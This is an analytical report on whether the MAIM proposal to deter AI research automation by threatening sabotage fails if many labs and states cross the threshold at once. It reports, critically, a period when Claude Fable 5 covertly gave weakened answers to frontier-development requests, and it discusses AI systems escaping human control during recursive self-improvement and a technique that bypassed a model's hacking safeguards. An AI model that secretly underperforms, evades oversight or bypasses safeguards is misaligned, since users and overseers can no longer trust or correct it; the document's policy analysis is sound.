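# Simultaneous crossing of an AI research automation threshold by many labs and states

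## What is the automation threshold, and what is it meant to trigger?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, build and test new AI systems, in part or in full. Some strategists want states to set a high degree of this automation as a threshold, and to threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any country that crosses it. In a simultaneous crossing, many companies and governments would reach the threshold at about the same time, so the threat would not single out any one country.

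The best-known proposal of this kind appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about a race between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. Its scheme is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, each state has a reason to hold back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival.

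### Degrees of automation

Research automation comes in degrees, and developers have been increasing it for several years. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this happened at the company. Until 2023 its staff wrote code much as other technology companies did, and then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Today's agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. In the stage still to come, agents would build and train models themselves. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point.

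*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, offers a finer scale. It is modeled on a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into tasks. The paper lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, from monitoring a training run to deciding what to scale up, and rates each from 0 to 5.

| Rating | What the AI does | What people still do |
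|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
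| 5, autonomous | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied this scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) quote the results in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. More than 90% of the company's AI research and development was at "collaborates" or above. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any of the work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic would therefore have already crossed a threshold set at level 3, but not one set at level 5.

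A company-wide average is a poor guide to whether anyone has crossed such a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may remain involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. The average would then conceal a closed loop. The reverse can also happen, with high automation in some tasks and little in the most important ones. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, uses its own five-level autonomy scale. Operational tasks such as running experiments and deploying models reached the fourth level, at which AI plans and iterates within objectives that people set. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at the second level, at which AI carries out procedures that people specify.

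It is less certain how much all this speeds up AI progress. Most of the available data comes from capability benchmarks, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that these may not reflect automation in real research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The paper nonetheless argues that the possibility of full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously.

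### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter the activity at the top of the scale, which they call an intelligence recursion. In an intelligence recursion, a large population of AIs does fully autonomous AI research to produce the next generation of AIs. Research in which AIs only assist people does not count, however much the AIs help.

Their illustration starts with a single AI that does research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner then makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. Experiments also need computing power and time to run, so progress would speed up by less than a millionfold, but even a small fraction of that gain would be dramatic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked of fitting a decade of research into a year, or into a month.

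States might worry about many uses of AI, but one reason to single out this activity is that it could lead to a strategic monopoly, in which one state's AI is so superior that rivals can no longer resist it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's center, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could invent and field new weapons faster than rivals could respond. Some of those weapons, such as far better missile defenses, might undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on promises of restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

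The recursion matters to this argument because it could turn a modest lead into a permanent one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive advantage for either hard to imagine. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country which automated its research first could scale it up so sharply that a gap of months would no longer be reassuring. This depends largely on how steeply progress would accelerate, which nobody can measure yet because nobody has run a recursion. Their fallback argument is that most leading AI companies are planning for one, and a state cannot rest its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

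The other reason is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers can no longer correct or stop. During a recursion, AIs would have great freedom to design their successors, with very little human oversight. The state that started the process might not control the result. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even that state's allies would have reason for alarm, because they would be in danger too. Unlike a monopoly, a loss of control does not require one state to be ahead of the others, and it could begin in any project that ran a recursion.

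### The threatened response

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a project that rivals see in either of these ways a destabilizing project, and calls disabling or slowing it a maiming attack. The paper's escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on AI facilities, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would start at the low end and escalate only if the project continued.

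The ladder lets a rival learn from a minor disruption that others object, and back down before anything worse happens. The state doing the sabotage cannot know in advance whether a mild measure will work, so it has reason to try one before a harsher one. Escalating gradually also lets that state demonstrate resolve.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only up to a point. MAD relies on the promise of a devastating second strike after an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core mechanism. Hendrycks and Khoja describe that mechanism as preemption, and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Rivals would disrupt a project once they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for its owner to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM can work even if the victim never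 learns who sabotaged it, because the risk of disruption is discouraging whoever the saboteur may be. But the scheme depends heavily on the judgment that a given project has become a threat, since that judgment triggers the response.

Sabotage is only part of the proposal, which also calls for states to discuss their red lines with one another, accept inspection and other forms of verification, and avoid fortifying AI facilities in ways that rivals would read as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence projects would make states want to sabotage them anyway. On this view, MAIM gives structure to a conflict that would otherwise be disorderly, and it needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify more reliably.

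### What successful deterrence requires

Deterrence means dissuading another party from an action by threatening harmful consequences. The red line is the point at which the deterring party has said, or at least implied, that it will respond. In the case of Taiwan, the action to be deterred is a large-scale Chinese attack, and the implicit red line is the start of one. The threatened response includes American military intervention and severe economic consequences, although the United States keeps its exact intentions ambiguous.

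Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. In denial, the would-be aggressor expects the action to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. In punishment, the action might succeed, but harm inflicted elsewhere, such as economic sanctions, would leave the aggressor worse off. A maiming attack on an AI project is an attempt at denial. Attacks at the top of the MAIM ladder, where the targets are no longer AI projects, are punishment.

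These definitions and examples come from MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay of April 2025 by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research organization that favors halting the development of superintelligence. Abecassis draws on the wider literature on deterrence to list seven conditions for success, which fall under three headings:

1. Red line: a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it.
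2. Red line: the deterring state can monitor it.
3. Red line: the deterring state can communicate it clearly.
4. Threat: the deterring state credibly has the capability to carry it out.
5. Threat: the deterring state credibly has the will to carry it out.
6. Calculation: the threatened cost outweighs the potential net gain.
7. Calculation: the other party is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

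Abecassis finds MAIM weak on several of these. Sabotage would probably delay an AI project without ending it, and a delay may not be enough to deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides down but didn't stop either. Abecassis acknowledges that this evidence is thin, but it suggests that a deterring state might also have to threaten punishment, at a greater risk of war.

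The most serious problem, in this analysis, is the red line, which *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example, on social media, of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, an effort that would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt. Abecassis replies that recursive improvement might move too fast for rivals to do so, and that a line drawn there leaves almost no margin for error. Progress toward the line is also gradual. A state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, and the speedup that AI gives researchers grows smoothly, with no obvious point at which to object.

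Moving the line earlier, to the capabilities that would make a recursion possible, creates other difficulties. Developers improve their models broadly, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. They cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can extend them considerably after the main training. A foreign intelligence service would have to follow all of this from a distance. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to admit inspectors, but Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat requires a line that the threatening state can already monitor.

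### Can a vague line deter?

In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If that proved too optimistic, the inspections that MAIM encourages could support earlier lines with wider margins.

Their more important answer is that a red line can work without being precise or fixed in advance. Deterrence consists of shaping how others perceive risk, and governments can do that through an exact public threshold, deliberate ambiguity, or continuing conversation with each other. Their main example is cyber deterrence. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival appears eager to find out, and no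 cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. They make a similar point about law, where an undefined word such as "reasonable" constrains behavior well enough. And if all other communication failed, a rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

They accept that a threat to attack anyone who reaches "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would achieve little, because the term is too vague to shape what a rival expects. Fully autonomous research by a huge number of AIs is much more concrete, but the boundary between an AI that leads a task and one that completes it with "little or no human involvement", in Epoch AI's wording, is still open to argument.

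The argument is persuasive up to a point. States do deter one another with vague threats, and critics who demand an exact threshold are probably asking for more than deterrence has needed elsewhere. But the power grid is a weaker precedent than it appears. Rivals may have left it alone for reasons unrelated to the nuclear threat, such as having little to gain from an attack in peacetime. The ambiguity in that case is also about how much damage would bring a nuclear response. An attack on a grid is still a distinct hostile act by a particular attacker, even when investigators struggle to identify the attacker, so a government can be vague about how much damage it will tolerate and still have a definite idea of whom it is warning.

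The literature on MAIM mostly takes that second kind of clarity for granted. Hendrycks and Khoja justify disruption by imagining a huge fleet of autonomous AIs "in a rival state", and write throughout about how others should respond to "a rival". *Superintelligence Strategy* warns states that seek a monopoly to expect sabotage of "their project". Abecassis, although a critic, also considers only the American and Chinese governments, each deterring the other. None of the seven conditions concerns how many parties have crossed the threshold. Supporters and critics alike have assumed that one project will reach full automation before its rivals do.

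## What exactly is the objection that everyone would cross at once?

The objection drops the assumption that one project will get there first. It has six steps:

1. The automation threshold is a level of AI research automation. A developer crosses it by reaching that level, wherever other developers stand.
2. Companies sell the tools that bring a developer to this level, or other developers copy them.
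3. The leading developers are close together.
4. Therefore they will all cross within a short time of one another.
5. Deterrence needs a trigger that picks out a particular offender.
6. Therefore the threat to sabotage whoever crosses has no target.

Evidence about products and companies can in principle settle the claims about tools and about the distance between developers, and the forecast in step 4 depends on both claims. Step 1 describes how MAIM's proponents have drawn the line, which they could change. No measurement of AI progress could confirm or refute the claim that deterrence needs a particular offender. The objection could therefore fail if developers cross far apart, or if a threat can work against several offenders at once.

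A brief search turned up no published work that makes the whole argument, though one may exist. Critics of MAIM have made most of its individual points, usually to support a different conclusion.

### Who holds which part

The idea of a fixed level comes from MAIM's proponents. The recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja would single out is defined without reference to what anyone else is doing, so it is an absolute threshold, meaning a trigger set at a fixed level of capability, computing power or automation. But one defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's rather than from the level itself.

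The claim about tools draws on Abecassis's point in MIRI's essay that a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Many researchers expect the same. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI systems first assist with programming and gradually become autonomous researchers. One, at a frontier company, said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research). If so, a company that sells a first-rate coding agent is also selling most of an automated researcher. But half of the 20 who gave a clear view on this expected AI companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. Models could also spread through copying,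 and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

Wildeford and Delaney also claim that the leaders are close together, with China only about six months behind the United States. They do not conclude that both countries would cross a red line together, and a six-month gap is not obviously small enough to imply that.

Even if the tools spread and the leaders are close, the forecast that all will cross also depends on each developer choosing to go ahead once it can. Starting a recursion takes more than having a coding agent. The developer must also decide to take people out of the work, and it needs a great deal of computing power. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a single frontier developer today has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI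 systems reach expert level at research and if they cost about as much to run as they do now. An ordinary customer who subscribes to the same agent has far less, so the developers who might cross together are a fairly small group.

The objection makes more sense as a claim about expectations than as a prediction that everyone would cross at once, since the policy is designed to stop them from crossing. A government that expects several countries to be able to cross at about the same time might doubt that saboteurs would target its own project in particular. The threat of sabotage would then fail as a deterrent before anyone had crossed.

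This reasoning depends on the claim that deterrence needs a particular offender, which has the least support in the literature. The closest source is again Wildeford and Delaney, who credit nuclear deterrence partly to attribution: a country under nuclear attack knows who launched the missiles and can retaliate against them. They argue that AI would make attribution harder because an AI-run attack could imitate another nation's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can work even when nobody can identify the saboteur. Both pairs are discussing whether a state can tell who attacked it, and neither asks what a state should do when it has correctly identified several offenders.

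The claim still has some merit. A threat influences a government only if crossing the line makes sabotage noticeably more likely. A saboteur with limited means who faces five offenders may hit only one or two, so each can hope to escape. Limited enforcement can still deter, since most drivers slow down even though police can stop only a few speeding cars. But police are not competing with the drivers. Under MAIM, the states that deter are also the states being deterred, so if everyone crosses, the enforcers have crossed too.

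### How close together is simultaneous?

Developers are unlikely to cross on the same day, so "simultaneous" has to allow for some spread. The crossing window is the time between the first and the last relevant developer passing the threshold. The response time is the time a state needs to detect a crossing, decide what to do and act. Crossings are simultaneous in effect when the crossing window is shorter than the response time. By the time a state has responded to the first crossing, the last developer has then crossed too.

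Suppose the first developer crosses the threshold on January 1 and the last crosses four months later, on May 1. A state that takes two months to respond acts on March 1, while the last developer is still two months from crossing, so the same act can disrupt the first developer and warn the last. A state that takes six months acts on July 1, two months after the last developer crossed, when there is nobody left to warn. AI progresses at the same pace in both cases. Both response times are only illustrations, as no estimate of the real figure seems to be public.

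Many cases would fall in between. If a third developer crosses on February 1, the faster state finds two offenders on March 1 instead of one. The practical question for a state is how many developers have crossed the threshold by the time it is ready to act.

The length of the window also depends on which parties count. Several American companies might cross within weeks of one another, and a Chinese company only much later. If states are the relevant parties, the window is the time between the first American crossing and the first Chinese one, which would be about six months on Wildeford and Delaney's estimate. The crossings would then be effectively simultaneous only for a state that needs more than six months to respond.

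States can shorten the response time by doing some of the work in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare disruptions, so planning need not begin on the day of a crossing. Detection may still be slow. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government that detects signs of a crossing must then choose between waiting for better information and acting on what it has.

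Moving up MAIM's escalation ladder also takes time. A state might give its first warning when only one developer had crossed the threshold, and still be escalating when the others crossed it.

### How long would a recursion leave to respond?

A response is useful only if it comes before the recursion has produced whatever the state fears. People disagree about how long that would take. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. They attribute to Abecassis the view that a recursion could happen in days to weeks, but that figure is their own, since MIRI's essay gives none. Arnold cites a more extreme possibility from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "fast takeoff" lasts minutes, hours or days.

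Recent modeling mostly favors the longer estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty. In some simulations from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), superintelligence follows fully automated AI research within months, while in others progress stops accelerating until more computing power arrives. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. Full automation of research comes later than that of coding, so the time from that point to superintelligence would be shorter.

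*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* approaches the question through *r*, the returns to research effort. As AI systems improve, they add to the supply of research labor, but new discoveries also become harder to make. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra labor outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions, and the estimates come from limited data, but even this acceleration would build up over many months.

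The time it takes to produce each new system sets another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time an AI takes to build its improved successor the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however quickly the improvements grow. That would require the generation time to fall rapidly toward zero. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially with a fixed generation time.

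Training runs for the largest models can currently take three months or more, and at that rate two generations would take half a year. Developers may find ways to avoid this delay, for example by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement such methods can produce. Unless they can produce a lot, a recursion that finishes within weeks looks unlikely.

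The length of the recursion determines when simultaneous crossing is the main difficulty. Let *W* be the crossing window, *R* the response time and *D* the time from the first crossing to the outcome that states fear. If *R* is longer than *D*, the state is too late, however many developers have crossed. If *R* is shorter than *W*, at least one developer has not yet crossed when the state acts. Simultaneous crossing is the distinctive problem only when

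*W* < *R* < *D*.

If all the developers cross within the same four-month window and each recursion lasts a year, a state that needs six months to respond can still act before any recursion finishes, but every developer will already have crossed the threshold. If the recursion lasted three weeks, the first developer would finish before the last one started. The state would have very little time, but there might well be only one project to stop. The objection is therefore strongest if recursion is slower, as MAIM's defenders expect, and they cannot answer it merely by showing that states would have months to act.

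A short crossing window also doesn't guarantee that developers will be equals afterwards. Ord warns that recursive improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same effect when they argue that a lead of months could become decisive. Their argument requires recursion to be fast enough to make such a lead decisive but slow enough for rivals to interrupt, which might be the case if it takes about a year.

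### Would a clearer line help?

Critics of MAIM also object that the red line is unclear and that outsiders may be unable to see anyone crossing it. These objections differ from the one about simultaneous crossing because they would apply even if a state had only one rival.

Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at the research organization RAND, makes the fullest case that there will be no clear line. In his early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, from "a thousand incremental steps". Biology and strategic decision-making, for instance, are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains, and new discoveries need validation and manufacture before they confer any advantage. Developers will probably also need new approaches to training, which would make progress even more uneven. No single moment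 would then give one country the chance to dominate the rest. Mazarr therefore prefers mutual promises not to attack, backed by investment in resilience, to threats of sabotage.

Gradual progress can still be fast. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led, for example, rose within half a year. A government could feel that it had faced a sudden change even if the progress came in many small steps.

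Mazarr's argument is also hard to reconcile with the objection from simultaneous crossing, which applies only if there is a threshold to cross. The same is true of Abecassis's worry that a rival cannot tell when an offense took place if the offender advances in small steps, even if there is only one offender. Mazarr concedes that the picture could change if "a single, profound threshold emerged" and forced one or both sides to confront possible strategic defeat.

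A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the underlying danger.

The complaint about visibility is mainly Arnold's. Intelligence services can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to observe. Companies also use their most advanced systems internally first, so a good deal of automation could happen out of sight. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models. This is close to the objection that everyone would cross at once, but AI Frontiers presents it as a burden on the intelligence services that would have to watch all the labs.

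A blurred line and poor visibility make simultaneous crossing more likely because they slow a government's response. A government will take longer to detect a crossing if visibility is poor, and longer to decide if it is unsure where the line lies. Either delay may cause it to miss a crossing window that a faster government could have used.

But the objection would still apply if the line were both sharp and visible. Suppose governments have agreed on an exact test, such as ten thousand AIs working on their successor for a full week without human involvement, and resident inspectors report every crossing within the hour. Three developers in three countries cross on March 1, March 20 and April 5. Governments need until the end of April to consult one another, choose a measure and prepare it, and by then they have three offenders. They could act against only the first, but the other two did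 the same thing within five weeks.

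## Do commercial coding agents carry every developer over the line?

The three developers in that example crossed within five weeks of one another. According to the objection, developers would cross close together because whatever lets one automate its research soon reaches the rest. Evidence from 2026 supports this claim for programming. The evidence is weaker for research as a whole, and weakest for the huge fleets of autonomous researchers that MAIM's proponents want to deter.

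A developer that is behind can catch up by buying a rival's coding agent, training its own model on the rival's outputs, or building on a model that anyone can download. It can also steal the rival's model, hire the rival's staff, or work out the same methods independently.

### Buying the agent

In November 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest model for general use, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Tokens are the word fragments AI companies use to measure and price text. A company with enough money can also buy the company behind a coding tool. In June, SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI, moved to buy the maker of the coding agent Cursor for $60 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

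Competitors use one another's agents. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported in September 2026 that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had used Anthropic's Claude Code to write, analyze and refine its own software (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). American companies restrict access by region, but the agencies describe a gray market of proxies that gets around this. They also describe whole teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions.

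Suppliers also limit what competitors may do with their tools. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. Such terms work only if customers respect them, so Anthropic built a limit into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's safety documentation, which says the model would give less effective help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can accelerate their own development, and it expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

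At first the limit was invisible, so a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Researchers objected loudly, and within about a day Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limit visible (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Willison quotes the company's assurance that users would see this every time.

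The limit probably sets a rival back only slightly, because most coding work is unaffected and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is also strong. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Opus 4.8 ranked second on one widely used index, four points behind Fable 5. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. If other suppliers do the same, their customers will move toward the threshold but remain behind them.

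A customer also depends on the supplier's government. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny it to all foreign nationals because of a technique that bypassed the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic complied by suspending the model for every customer, including Americans. It came back on July 1 with a new filter (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A foreign laboratory that had organized its research around the model would have lost it for almost three weeks. The US government can therefore keep some developers below the threshold without sabotage, at least while they rely on American products.

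### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They say the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Several of the alleged targets were skills that matter for automating research, including software engineering and the ability to work as an agent. The agencies also say that distillation significantly shortens development times. Anthropic had made a similar complaint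 in February. Lawfare reported its claim that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Copying can apparently begin within about three months of a model's release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and by September the agencies were reporting that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of its data to train Kimi-K3, despite the interruption in June.

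The advisory gives little supporting evidence, and some of its dates conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain the discrepancy, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have been used to train the original R1.

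When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation is also legal and common outside China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

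The technical papers in the Reuters review show what the method can transfer. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on a programming problem, then trained a smaller model on the results. A fleet of research agents would need that kind of coordination, but on far harder problems.

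Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Outsiders also cannot distill a model that its developer uses only internally. Distillation keeps a follower close behind the leader but is unlikely to bring it to the threshold at the same moment.

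### Open models, staff, theft and rediscovery

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run it on their own machines. Nobody can remotely suspend such a model or divert its users' requests to a weaker one. American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have been building products on Chinese open models. If someone published a model that could do AI research by itself, everyone with enough chips would gain that ability on the same day. That would come closer to what the objection describes than anything else on the list, but the best open models still trail the best closed ones.

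Researchers also spread methods among American companies when they change jobs. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic in May 2026. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, had left by June. These moves are weaker evidence about the gap between the United States and China, which matters more for deterrence between states.

Someone who stole a model's weights would get all of its abilities at once and could remove the safeguards. In the September accusations, the agencies describe a less complete transfer, in which companies collected outputs through accounts and proxies rather than taking the weights. Wildeford and Delaney's belief that China could steal an American model is a judgment about what is possible.

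Independent discovery is hard to measure because a developer that finds a method by itself may also be copying others, but there is some reason to think it is common. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Competent teams working this way will often find the same fixes. Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues raised this point in only three transcripts, doubting that companies could keep an advantage for long given staff movement, espionage and parallel discovery.

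### Crossing without a decision

A developer could pass an automation threshold without anyone there deciding to. For example, a company's agents might run experiments overnight while researchers check the results and correct mistakes each morning. If its supplier releases a better model and mistakes become rare, the researchers might start checking once a week, and eventually only when something breaks. The work would then have moved from "collaborates" to "leads" or beyond on Epoch AI's scale, although managers had approved only a software upgrade.

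Something like the early part of this story has already happened at Anthropic. Over a year, its staff became steadily less likely to correct Claude or take over from it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also released new versions of Fable in June, September and November. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude produces code faster than people can check it. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies would then try to remove the humans "by all means".

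A threat of sabotage can't influence a developer that doesn't realize it has a choice to make. A developer using commercial coding agents may not know which upgrade will take it over the line, so it could not reliably promise to stay below, and it may learn that it has crossed only when the sabotage begins. The most consequential decision might be the supplier's, since releasing a new model could push customers in several countries over the line on the same day.

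Accidental crossing is much less plausible at the level Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. A team can start letting agents lead its experiments without ever deciding to, but it would have to acquire the chips and money for a recursion deliberately.

### Would developers sell a model that can do research?

Developers may also stop selling their best models once those models can do AI research. Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about this in their 2025 interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They had invited 182. Seven participants worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and referrals.

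The paper gives two different counts of how many expected companies to keep such models for themselves. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved" for use inside companies or governments. A later chart covers only the 20 who gave a clear answer. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more nuanced answer.

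Field and colleagues do not reconcile the two counts, but part of the difference probably comes from the wording. The abstract describes a trend toward internal use, while the chart is about whether companies will release models that can meaningfully accelerate AI research. Someone who expects companies to sell a weaker version and keep the full one could fit the abstract's description and still be "nuanced" in the chart. Wording can't explain the whole difference, because ten plus six is only 16, so at least one of the 17 must have been left out of the chart as unclear or counted as expecting public release. The method may also have contributed, since the researchers used Claude to sort the answers for the chart, while the first author identified the paper's broader themes alone.

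Neither figure is a good estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. The sample was small and not random, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to take part. The participants' reasons are more useful than the figures.

Participants who expected secrecy most often cited competition. In 12 transcripts, they said releasing a research-capable model would help rivals catch up. In 10, they mentioned limited computing power, because chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One former frontier researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. In 6, they mentioned security, including the risk of distillation.

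On the other side, participants in ten transcripts cited financial pressure. A startup founder said that companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that holding a model back is expensive when investors want to see revenue grow. Seven transcripts include the possibility that governments would prevent companies from hoarding such models. Others mention company culture and the profits to be made from customers who know fields that AI companies don't.

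Events since then partly support both sides. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but offered it to only a few organizations because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later the company was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. The version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went to what Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access to the successor to Mythos 5.

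Anthropic withheld Mythos because of concerns about hacking, not to protect a lead in AI research, and the delay was short. But its own researchers benefited in the meantime. In March, a month before the announcement, it polled 130 research staff about how Mythos Preview affected their work. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, an estimate Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. The staff therefore had the model around three months before the public could buy anything comparable.

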